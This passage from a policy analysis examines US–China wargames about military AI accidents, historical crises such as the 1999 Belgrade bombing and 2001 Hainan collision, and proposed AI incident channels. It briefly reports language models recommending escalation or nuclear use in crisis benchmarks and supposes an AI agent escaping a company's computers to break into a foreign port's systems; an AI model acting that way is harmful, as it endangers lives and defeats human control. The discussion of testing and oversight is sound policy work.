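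Expert judgment is another possible check. In November 2025, George Mason's institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO military representatives in an Arctic crisis. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the model kept up believable pressure through legal claims, deniable operations and cuts in energy exports. But specialists on Russia found it too rational, and it never made a nuclear threat. The organizers' instructions penalized escalation, which partly accounts for this restraint. A model playing Xi Jinping would raise the same problem, and outsiders know less about how he would behave in a war.

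Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models are evidence about models, not people. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no game using language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. One of Matlin's worries is that a model may also act as the control team, so its wording determines both what a player attempts and what happens next.

League and Dawson accept that models are poor substitutes for people, but they expect future leaders to decide with AI advice, so a model's tendencies would affect the crisis. The outcome would still depend on which advice the leaders accepted. George Mason's players said they would have taken GPT-4's suggestions on evacuation and humanitarian aid. Nobody asked whether they would also have taken its advice to avoid offensive action, and finding out would require human players.

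## How far the results can be trusted

Games with human players have their own weaknesses, most of which the people who run them know. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue for using games as research anyway, because some events are too rare or hard to observe for other methods. Tecott (2022), reviewing their work in *Article Review 157*, lists four advantages they claim games have over surveys: players become absorbed in the scenario, many resemble real officials, they decide in groups, and they face the consequences of their choices.

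Some of the AI games lack the last advantage. Hoover's scripted president used the weapon regardless of what the players advised, and in the CSIS game Purple attacked regardless of what Green did. Tecott points out that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still be a poor guide to what officials would do.

### Americans playing Chinese officials

Hoover, CSIS, RAND, CNAS and the Atlantic Council report no players from mainland China in their AI games. Wargamers reply that a well-prepared American can play the Chinese side. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* draws on one player's experience leading the enemy side in nine military games in five years, with support from intelligence agency experts. Such a player knows a rival's forces and doctrine well and has a strong incentive to exploit the American team's mistakes.

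This kind of knowledge is more useful for predicting how a military will use its ships and missiles than for predicting whether a leader will escalate. Timothy Heath of RAND explains in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023) that the first decision depends mostly on facts about the two militaries, while the second also depends on the economy, domestic politics, allies and whatever else the leader cares about. Games about AI accidents are mainly about whether to escalate, where an American's guess about Beijing is least reliable.

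Chinese players have taken part in other crisis simulations, though not ones about AI. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, spent nearly two decades helping to run a crisis-prevention project with Chinese partners. His *Avoiding the Abyss* (2024) describes a simulation in which the American side moved an aircraft carrier away from the crisis to reduce tension. The Americans were completely surprised when the Chinese players saw this as escalation, because the carrier was now out of range of Chinese missiles but its aircraft could still reach the area. In another simulation, the Americans did not realize that the Chinese players resented the presence of a Japanese ship named after a warship from Japan's aggression against China in the 1930s.

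An all-American game would probably have missed both reactions. This problem is worst when a result depends on how China interprets a signal, as it did when the Americans playing China backed down in George Mason University's game. Chinese scholars and former officials are also imperfect substitutes for Xi Jinping, but they make different mistakes from Americans, so comparing how the two groups play would be informative.

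### Scripted accidents

Organizers who want to study the response to an AI accident have to build one into the game, so their games cannot show how likely such accidents are. At best, a game can help show how often an accident would lead to war.

Most wargamers would accept this. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises officials who want a number to use another method. Tecott reports that Lin-Greenberg and colleagues also think games are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen, but finds this too modest. If repeated games show that some detail makes players more aggressive, that is a reason to expect more aggression in a real crisis with the same detail. But games can't show how often a ship's software misfires, however many are played. That figure has to come from testing and records of near misses.

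The results also depend on the events leading up to the accident. Heath says designers usually start with the present-day world and add a trigger, such as an incident near Taiwan. But today's world includes strong reasons for peace, such as trade and nuclear weapons, so players often find escalation to war implausible. Heath would rather base scenarios on how great powers have gone to war in the past, typically after a long period of growing hostility and a series of military crises. Players might easily contain a misfire in a scenario resembling the present but fail to contain the same misfire in one of Heath's.

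### Fear without danger

Players in a tabletop exercise don't expect to die, and Tecott considers it a leap to assume that they would think and behave like leaders responsible for millions of lives. Wargamers reply that players become more involved than outsiders expect. Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed crisis games during the Cold War, recalled that people "got desperately involved" and felt that their pride and reputations were at stake, according to the Hoover Institution's *America’s China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem*.

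Schneider and colleagues have some evidence that players at least concentrate. They gave the same scenario to players in an online version of their game and to survey respondents, then asked both groups questions about it. Among the players, 97.5 percent answered correctly, compared with 73 percent of the survey respondents. But players can concentrate without feeling afraid, and a player who worries about looking foolish is under much less strain than a president who has not slept for two days.

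The missing fear could skew the results in either direction. Players may take more risks because nobody will die, or they may stay calm more easily because no crowd is demanding revenge. Swaine's simulations suggest that Chinese leaders may be especially afraid of looking weak just before a major Communist Party meeting, and that American leaders may be less flexible early in a new presidency. Organizers can write such pressures into a briefing, as Hoover did with angry posts on Chinese social media, but players won't lose office for ignoring them.

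### Organizers with something to prove

Games take a lot of time and money, so whoever arranges one usually has a reason. The Hoover Institution essay gives an example from the early twentieth century, when supporters of air power asked the Army War College to include aircraft in its games. The facilitators restricted what the aircraft could do, so the aircraft made little difference, and opponents gained a new argument against investing in them.

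In April 2023, members of Congress played a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, said the game showed the need to "arm Taiwan to the teeth." The committee was then considering a large package of military aid. In most such games, players decide how to defend Taiwan, and the designers assume that the United States should.

The essay recommends asking who paid for a game, who played, what the rules assumed and who gains from publicity. The answers help a reader decide how much weight to give a finding, though they do not invalidate it. A finding is easier to believe when it goes against the organizers' interests, as when CNAS's players doubted the rules that CNAS proposed.

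Readers also need a record of what happened in a game, partly so they can check the control team, which judges players' moves. Tecott warns that control teams often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. The Institute for Security and Technology and CNAS published little about what their teams decided. Organizers have a fair reason for discretion, since officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them. But Schneider and colleagues collected no identifying information and made their data public, so it is sometimes possible to publish data and still protect players' privacy. Hoover also wants to build an open archive of wargames, according to PolicyEd, its educational website.

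### A game with 115 teams

Repeating a game many times solves some of these problems. Between 2018 and 2020, Schneider and colleagues ran their game with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. The players came from the United States and 34 other places, including Taiwan but not mainland China.

Each team acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor, Other State. The organizers randomly chose whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear missiles for a time, and whether the team learned that Other State had the same kind of weapon against it. A team could get either condition, both or neither. Teams first planned a response to an uprising that Other State had stirred up, then to an invasion in which Other State was also preparing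 its nuclear forces.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 percent did in the second. An organizer who ran the second crisis once would therefore have had a 91 percent chance of seeing no nuclear use at all. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. They made up 21 percent of the teams that had it and were safe from attack themselves, and 11 percent of those that had it but were also vulnerable. These percentages imply about eight teams. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, all eight would have been among the teams that had it less than once in 200 tries. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

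Teams at risk of losing control of their missiles were mostly cautious, although many analysts had expected that fear to make a government strike early. Some, however, gave lower-ranking commanders or automated systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons. One planned to tell the world that all its nuclear sites could retaliate on their own. By contrast, the groups in Hoover's game about the Chinese navy would not let a machine fire even a ship's guns. Players who reject automation in one scenario may accept it in another if they fear that their orders will not get through.

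The game still had some of the usual limits. Teams had no opponent and never learned what their plans led to. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their second plan anyway, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than it looks. Repeating the game lets researchers measure how players differ from one another, but it doesn't correct for the ways they all differ from real leaders.

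### The embassy in Belgrade

Real accidents offer another check on the wargame results. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military agency but had used faulty maps. No AI was involved, but wrong data can cause a similar error in a targeting program.

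American officials called the bombing an accident, but Beijing did not believe them. According to Swaine, China had taken Yugoslavia's side in the war and saw NATO as the aggressor, so the Chinese were inclined to think the attack was deliberate. Beijing at first refused to communicate with Washington and orchestrated attacks on American diplomatic buildings in China. When the two sides started talking, the Americans used words such as "regret." Swaine considers this a missed chance to calm things down.

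The crisis began to ease only after President Clinton apologized on May 10 and again on May 13, and ordered American missions in China to fly their flags at half-mast. Relations took several months to recover, according to Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar of US–China relations (Wu 2008, in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*). Wu faults Washington for a slow and insufficient response, and Beijing for failing to protect American diplomatic buildings in China and for adopting a conspiracy theory.

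Swaine wrote in 2024 that many Chinese people still thought the bombing was intentional. The crisis ended anyway, so a government that causes an accident may not have to convince the other side that it was accidental.

### The collision near Hainan

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane with 24 people aboard collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles from Hainan. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives a detailed chronology of the first days. The last row of the table comes from the Los Angeles Times (2001) and the White House (2001), which published the letter that ended the standoff.

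| Time after the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | The damaged EP-3 lands at a Chinese military airfield |
| About 13 hours | China announces the collision and blames the United States |
| About 18 hours | The American commander in the Pacific gives a different account |
| About 63 hours | An American general meets the detained crew |
| About 4 days | Secretary of State Colin Powell writes to a Chinese vice premier |
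| 10 days | The American ambassador sends a letter of regret, and China announces the crew's release |

A diplomat interviewed for ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) recalled that officials in Washington did not at first know the condition of the crew or the aircraft, and that the embassy in Beijing had nothing to report yet. By midnight in Washington, about four hours after the collision, it was the lead story on CNN, so the American public heard about the crisis well before China made its first statement.

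The two governments mostly argued about who was at fault. China said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into its fighter. Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander, said the slow, heavy EP-3 had been flying straight when the fighter bumped its wing. The Congressional Research Service judged that the Chinese pilot had made a fatal error while flying close to impress or intimidate the crew. The same pilot had once held up his e-mail address for an American crew to read, and the United States had complained about such close flying months before the collision.

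President Bush demanded the prompt return of the crew and the plane, while President Jiang Zemin demanded an apology. In Wu's view, both governments' handling of the collision caused the diplomatic crisis, not the collision itself. Wu criticizes Washington for sending three destroyers to the South China Sea and for Bush's tough public statement, and Beijing for holding the crew so long.

American officials expressed regret several times, but this was not enough. The two sides then negotiated every word of a letter from the American ambassador. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" that the pilot had been lost and that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times that adding "very" before "sorry" had broken the deadlock. China said it was releasing the crew on humanitarian grounds. The letter did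 not formally apologize or admit that the EP-3 had caused the collision.

### What the games leave out

In both crises, the wording of an apology mattered more than any military move. Hoover's list of responses to the killing of Chinese fishermen did not include an apology, so its statistics may leave out what past crises suggest is the most important response.

The games also leave out much of the waiting in a real crisis and the uncertainty that comes with it, because players know when the next move will begin. Hoover's teams planned seven days at a time. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, more than two days passed before an American official could see the detained US aircrew.

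The games seem right to assume that each side will distrust the other's explanation of an accident. Swaine's simulations suggest that each side tends to treat the other's uncoordinated actions as part of a plan, and that Chinese leaders see American military movements as especially deliberate. If a weapon on an American destroyer misfired, it would be hard to convince those leaders that it was an accident.

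Swaine summarizes a pattern in how Beijing behaves in such crises, which two Chinese experts, Wang Jisi and Xu Hui, connect with a saying from Mao's time: "on just grounds, to our advantage, and with restraint." China protests strongly, demands an apology, compromises, tells its public that the compromise is a success, and returns to normal relations while keeping the grievance on record. Wu similarly writes that China cares about sovereignty, dignity and symbolic gestures, while the United States is more practical and puts more weight on direct communication. If so, a symbolic gesture such as lowering flags might do more to calm Beijing than a technical report on why the software failed.

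The pattern is only partly reassuring, because Chinese players and military writers have suggested that an opponent's preparations for a strike can count as a first strike and so justify a forceful response. If Washington put its forces on alert as a precaution after an AI accident, Beijing might see the alert as an attack and the accident as its opening move.

Chinese writing on military AI includes the idea of a battlefield "singularity." CNAS says that Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" in a crisis, which includes avoiding an accidental war. Both suggest that Chinese officers understand the danger of losing control, but neither shows how they would judge an American claim that a machine had fired by itself. A game with Chinese players could explore that question.

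### Whether accidents start wars

Shugart acknowledges in the CNAS report that few major wars have begun with an accident, although there have been close calls, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* says leaders in both countries generally want to avoid war. If they do, an accident gives them a problem to solve rather than a new reason to fight.

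The Belgrade and Hainan crises support this view, but two cases are very little evidence. Even if one in four such accidents led to war, there would be a 56 percent chance that neither of these two did. Shugart also gives reasons a future crisis between the United States and China could be more dangerous than the historical record suggests.

An incident would probably happen in waters or airspace that China considers its own. Beijing would see an intrusion, while Washington would see a challenge to freedom of navigation, which the US Navy has defended for two centuries. The EP-3 crisis was partly this kind of dispute, because China objected to American surveillance flights off its coast. Washington avoided the issue in its letter by expressing sorrow about the landing and saying nothing against the flights. That would be harder if the deaths had occurred off Taiwan, where China cares far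 more about the principle.

Shugart also worries that the two militaries lack the dependable links that Washington and Moscow had in the Cold War, and that Beijing may not answer when Washington calls. Contact was also slow in the 1999 and 2001 crises, which ended peacefully, but neither government had to make a military decision within hours. In 2001 the American plane was already on the ground, and delay mainly prolonged the crew's detention.

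Shugart's most important reason is the advantage of striking first. If two navies are equally good, the larger one usually wins, but a successful surprise salvo can make the smaller navy the larger one within minutes. For example, a fleet of 10 ships is at a disadvantage against 12, but not if it sinks four of them before they fire. China's land-based missiles would do the most damage if they caught American aircraft on the ground, ships in port and commanders at their headquarters. A government that expected an attack would therefore have a strong reason to act before it came.

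This pressure barely existed in 1999 or 2001, because neither side expected a war. It would matter much more if an accident happened during a standoff like the one in Hoover's scenario. In one of Swaine's simulations with Chinese and American players, a collision between a Philippine coast guard vessel and a Chinese surveillance vessel grew into an armed conflict that drew in the United States. One simulation is not enough to estimate how likely that is, but this one had Chinese players, unlike the AI games.

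The closest real standoff was in 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two carrier groups. Wu credits both governments with preventing a clash. China announced its exercises in advance and privately assured Washington that they would stay limited. American commanders opposed a proposal to send the carriers through the Taiwan Strait, and Washington told Beijing that the ships would stay out. But China could do little about American carriers at the time, and many analysts think that weakness helped drive its later military buildup. Because of the missiles China has since acquired, both sides would now have more to gain from shooting first, and neither the 1996 standoff nor the two accidents show what leaders would do under those conditions.

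## Agreements and channels proposed to contain an AI incident

During the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, the US and Chinese governments gave each other some warning of their plans, but an AI accident would come without warning. Several think tanks have therefore proposed confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI, which would either make accidents rarer or give the two governments a prepared way to explain one.

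If an American weapon kills Chinese citizens by accident, an explanation from Washington can prevent retaliation only if it reaches the right people in Beijing in time and they believe it.

Both governments have reasons to want such measures. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that each sees AI as central to the rivalry but also worries about its security risks. The Chinese government warned in a 2021 paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Beijing is also concerned about the security of the Communist Party's rule, so the two sides may mean different things when they agree to discuss AI's "risks."

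### What the case rests on

The exercises suggest that American officials would want to talk to Beijing in a crisis involving AI. In the CSIS game about invented countries, both groups looked for ways to reach the rival's leaders, and all four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency came to think cooperation with China was vital. But no organizer seems to have published a comparison of teams with and without a working line to Beijing. The belief that such a line would calm a crisis comes mostly from the Cold War.

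During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American spy ship, in what Israel called a mistake. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward the ship and used the new hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. This agreement is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, because it covers events that no leader ordered and expects the responsible government to report them.

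The messages in these precedents were easier to accept than one about an AI accident would be. In 1967 the American aircraft had not hurt any Soviet citizens. After a misfire that killed Chinese citizens, Washington would be asking Beijing to accept its explanation, and Beijing did not accept the American explanation for the bombing of its Belgrade embassy.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| American officials would want to talk to Beijing | Exercises by CSIS and RAND |
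| Rules of conduct reduce dangerous encounters | The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| A quick message can prevent a misreading | A few Cold War cases, such as 1967 |
| Better testing makes accidents rarer | Argument and general engineering experience |
| A rival would believe that a machine fired by itself | Argument only |

### Preventing an incident and preparing for one

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes measures that prevent an AI crisis from those that prepare governments to handle one. Most proposals mainly do one or the other. A government that relies only on prevention will have to improvise its response once a weapon has fired.

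The list that Horowitz and Scharre published in 2021 includes both kinds:

- **Testing.** Militaries would publicly commit to careful testing, share some information about how they do it, and work toward common standards. This is meant to prevent accidents. After one, a government could also point to its record as evidence that it takes the problem seriously.
- **Off-limits areas.** Governments would agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain places. A misfire could not happen there unless someone had broken the agreement.
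- **Markings.** A visible sign would tell other crews that a craft is autonomous, so that they could give it more room.
- **Nuclear limits.** People would keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and states would not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. These limits would not stop a ship's guns from misfiring, but they would make it harder for a machine to turn the crisis into a nuclear one.
- **An incidents agreement.** Modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, it would set rules for autonomous systems and give the two militaries a regular place to discuss what went wrong.
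- **Talks between officers and between scholars.** These would give each side some idea of how the other uses AI and whom to call.

Shugart later turned some of these ideas into detailed rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, which CNAS and Hoover tested on wargame players. The 2026 proposals are broader and were written for particular summits.

CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, came out before the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May. It proposes that each government test any AI system before using it to support nuclear, military or crisis decisions. The tests would cover a tendency to escalate, bias for or against particular countries, invented facts, vulnerability to malicious prompts, and a failure to leave decisions to people. Neither side would have to reveal source code, classified data or sensitive military procedures.

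Jensen and Atalan base this on tests of language models. In one benchmark, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. In a follow-up study, the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 percent of crisis scenarios. Jensen and Atalan emphasize Chinese models, although two American ones, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory as Qwen2. The models in the first benchmark are also old, and nuclear use was much rarer in the larger test that CSIS and Scale AI published in December 2026.

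Such large differences between models and between tests are a good reason to test a system before relying on it, but they also make any single score a poor basis for trust. The tests are also designed for AI advisers. They might show that a program in Beijing tends to interpret accidents as attacks, but finding out that the software on an American destroyer confuses fishing boats with attackers would take trials at sea, with real boats and realistic crowding.

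To prepare for AI incidents that affect national security, CSIS proposes a standing channel through which leaders could find out whether an apparent signal was official policy, a machine error, or the result of someone manipulating the machine. The American players in the Harvard game had no time to devise an explanation, but an existing channel would at least have given them a way to send one.

CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, proposes that experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice, and that the US and Chinese governments start discussing AI in conventional weapons. The governments would consider cases such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target, or a drone ship colliding with another country's. Discussing these cases in advance would make it easier for them to tell an accident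 from an intended attack.

The CNAS proposal depends on officials talking before an incident, while a standing channel is mainly for use afterward. The two would work best together, because a message about "automatic mode" or "loss of control" is more useful if both sides already agree on what those words mean.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023, in California, Biden and Xi launched an official dialogue on AI. It met in May 2024 but not again for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents with advanced AI.

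In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Their statement covers the final decision, but not the programs that detect missiles, assess the enemy's intentions or suggest targets. The false warnings in the Institute for Security and Technology's nuclear exercise could therefore all happen without either country violating the statement. CNAS's proposed expert talks are meant to address details like these.

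Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

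Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on September 25. Each government published its own list of results, including The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments, are nearly the same:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
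|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names is less important than it looks, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In its older sense, the term would limit the channel to machines far more capable than people and exclude incidents such as a misfiring gun. Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or mentions weapons.

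Lonergan quotes the Chinese government's separate account of the leaders' conversation, which adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control." Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI channel among the eight outcomes. Apart from those eight, it mentions an agreement that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The governments were thus planning separate arrangements for AI and military crises, and a misfiring AI weapon would be covered by both or by neither.

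*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a November 10 Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

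Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI should always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, among other things. The account does not mention the incident channel, a session of the dialogue, or any agreement on military AI.

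Bessent announced such an agreement the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions," which is much narrower. A person would have to approve a warship's defensive fire under the broad version, but perhaps not under the narrow one. Udinmwen reported on November 28 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

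Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and their governments may count that as the promised exchange. By early December, there was no clear public sign that the dialogue had held its own session or that anyone could yet send a message through the channel. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### An AI-controlled ship fires on militia boats

If an American destroyer's AI system accidentally fired on militia boats today, as one did in Hoover's game, several people would have to tell the Chinese side different things at different times.

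| Time after the shots | Who could speak | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The destroyer's captain, by ship's radio | We have stopped firing and want to help survivors |
| First hours | The Pentagon, to the Chinese military | Washington did not order this; the AI system is off on every ship; rescue aircraft are on their way |
| First day | The president, to Xi | Regret for the deaths and a promise to investigate |
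| Days and weeks | Officers and engineers | What the software detected, how the crew had set it, and what has changed |

The early messages matter partly because of the rescue flights. Chinese forces would see more American aircraft approaching the place where Americans had just killed Chinese citizens. Johnson's message about the Liberty was meant to address a similar problem.

It is unclear where the new AI channel fits in this sequence. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described it as a way for either side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. The channel suits a case where an AI agent escapes from a company's computers and breaks into a foreign port's systems. It may not cover a destroyer's fire-control software, which might not count as a model. The officials who negotiated the channel work on trade and finance, so they would have to get their facts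 about a destroyer from the Navy, which might already be talking to the Chinese military on another line.

The safest arrangement would probably be to send the first message over the military line and use the AI channel later if the fault might affect other systems or an outsider might have tampered with the software. Officials would have to settle this in advance, because if the Treasury and the Pentagon gave different accounts on the first day, Beijing might conclude that at least one was lying.

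Early accounts are often wrong even when nobody is lying. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a highly automated combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew decided to fire. American officials first said the airliner had been outside its normal corridor and descending toward the ship. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been inside the corridor and climbing.

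A first message should contain very little. Of the three explanations in CSIS's proposal, Washington might be able to rule out official policy within an hour, because it knows what it ordered, but telling machine error from malicious manipulation could take weeks. If an official blamed a software fault on the first day and Chinese hackers on the tenth, they would struggle to convince anyone in Beijing of either.

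A message also has to reach the people who might respond with force. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach Russian warning radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Similarly, a message about a misfire would be of little use if a trade official in Beijing received it but did not pass it on to naval commanders preparing to return fire.

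### Why Beijing might believe it

A claim that the shooting was an accident is weak evidence by itself, since a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing. If Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that the attack was deliberate, and Washington would call it an accident either way, the claim should leave their estimate at 50 percent.

Washington's actions can change China's estimate of whether an incident was an accident if they would put an attacker at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington would switch off the AI system and pull the destroyer back 80 percent of the time after an accident, but only 20 percent of the time after a deliberate attack. Seeing Washington do this should raise China's estimate that the incident was an accident from 50 to 80 percent. A second, independent action that was just as informative would raise it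 to 94 percent.

Washington would need to connect the change in software to movements Beijing can watch. For example, American officers could say when the guns stopped, which way each ship would turn and when the next aircraft would take off. China could check all of this by radar within hours. If these statements were accurate, Beijing would have somewhat more reason to believe the ones it could not check.

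The Navy could also share part of the destroyer's record, such as the time of each shot and where the software placed each boat. China could compare these with its own radar tracks and survivors' accounts. The Navy would not want to reveal how well its radar works or how its software recognizes a threat, so the extract might be too short to convince a suspicious reader. Beijing might also suspect forgery, though inventing a detailed record is risky when the other side has recordings of the same event.

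Earlier reports of harmless malfunctions would also help, which favors a low reporting threshold. But if the threshold is too low, officers who receive routine alerts every day may stop reading them carefully.

As in 1999 and 2001, Washington would probably also have to apologize or express regret, whatever the engineers found.

### Whether anyone would pick up the phone

A channel also helps only if someone answers. The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the two defense ministries agreed on one in 2008, but the record since then gives good reason to doubt that China would pick up. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for the region, said that American calls on the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room.

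China has also cut contact on purpose. In August 2022 it canceled several kinds of military talks because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Chinese defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary on the day an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. Senior military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

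Chinese officers may leave crisis calls unanswered partly because they have little authority to discuss a crisis before the party's leaders have decided on a position. Another reason is that Chinese officials have long suspected that better crisis communication makes the United States bolder near China's coast. On that view, leaving calls unanswered is a deterrent because it makes American commanders more cautious.

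The best counterexample comes from the last months of Trump's first term, when American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to say that no attack was coming, and Li took both calls. This shows that a military line can carry the kind of reassurance the proposals call for, though two calls can't establish how China would behave after a deadly accident.

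By late 2026, US and Chinese defense officials were meeting fairly regularly. They met on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which is based on a Pentagon statement. China's defense ministry said this was the fourth such meeting and that it also dealt with avoiding miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

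The US–China memorandum on crisis communication was progressing slowly. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, attributes the delay to disagreements within the American administration. The two sides had hoped to finish it before the Shenzhen meeting, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention a memorandum.

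Adding channels would help less than if they failed independently, because when the leadership in Beijing decides to stay silent, nobody answers any of them. If Beijing answered each of three lines half the time, the chance of reaching someone would be 87.5 percent if the failures were unrelated, and lower if they were related.

A text link with Beijing, like the one Washington and Moscow first set up, could carry an American explanation even while Chinese leaders refused to talk, because a duty officer can receive a message without being allowed to discuss it. Washington and Moscow's use of text instead of a telephone gave leaders time to read each message and have it translated carefully. Operators test the line every hour, so each side knows that someone is there.

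This helps only when the United States has an incident to explain. If a Chinese ship misfired, as in the game that Keating joined, Beijing would have to send the first message. Its habit of staying silent until the leadership agrees on a position would then be most dangerous, because Americans would be deciding how to respond to the deaths of their own people.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

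Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. She does not consider this a fatal flaw, because both proposals leave the two countries free to develop AI and do not change the balance of power between them. She argues for judging the proposals as confidence-building measures, not as arms control.

If a government fails to report an incident through the channel, its rival is about as badly informed as it would be without one. An unverifiable pledge on human involvement could do more harm, because a government that believed it might relax when it shouldn't. If American commanders assumed that a person had approved every Chinese shot, they would be more likely to mistake a malfunction for an order from Beijing.

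CNAS acknowledges that Beijing has complied poorly with earlier commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. But it argues that talks are useful even between governments that do not trust each other, because diplomats can use them to warn firmly how the United States would respond to particular actions. The talks could therefore support deterrence as well as reassurance.

### The false excuse

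An aggressor could also use a channel for admitting accidents to excuse a deliberate attack. China might sink a Philippine patrol boat with an AI-controlled ship, report a malfunction within minutes, and wait to see whether Washington accepted the explanation. If Washington did, China would have lost little.

A state can use a malfunction as an excuse without an official channel, though, and using one has drawbacks. The state can expect questions about which system failed and what it will do about the others. China would struggle to be believed if it kept the same ships on patrol with the same software. It would also be telling its rivals, its neighbors and its own leaders that its weapons do not work properly.

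A false claim of malfunction also becomes less believable with repetition. One malfunction is plausible, but few would believe three that each helped China in a territorial dispute. The excuse is therefore most tempting for a rare act with high stakes, such as the opening shot of an attack on Taiwan. In that case, American commanders would be unwise to stand down because of a message, and the proposals do not require them to. They could accept the explanation provisionally, keep their defenses ready, and watch what other Chinese forces did next.

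### Slowing American forces

Other skeptics worry that any agreement would hold back the United States more than China, because American officials would feel bound by it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

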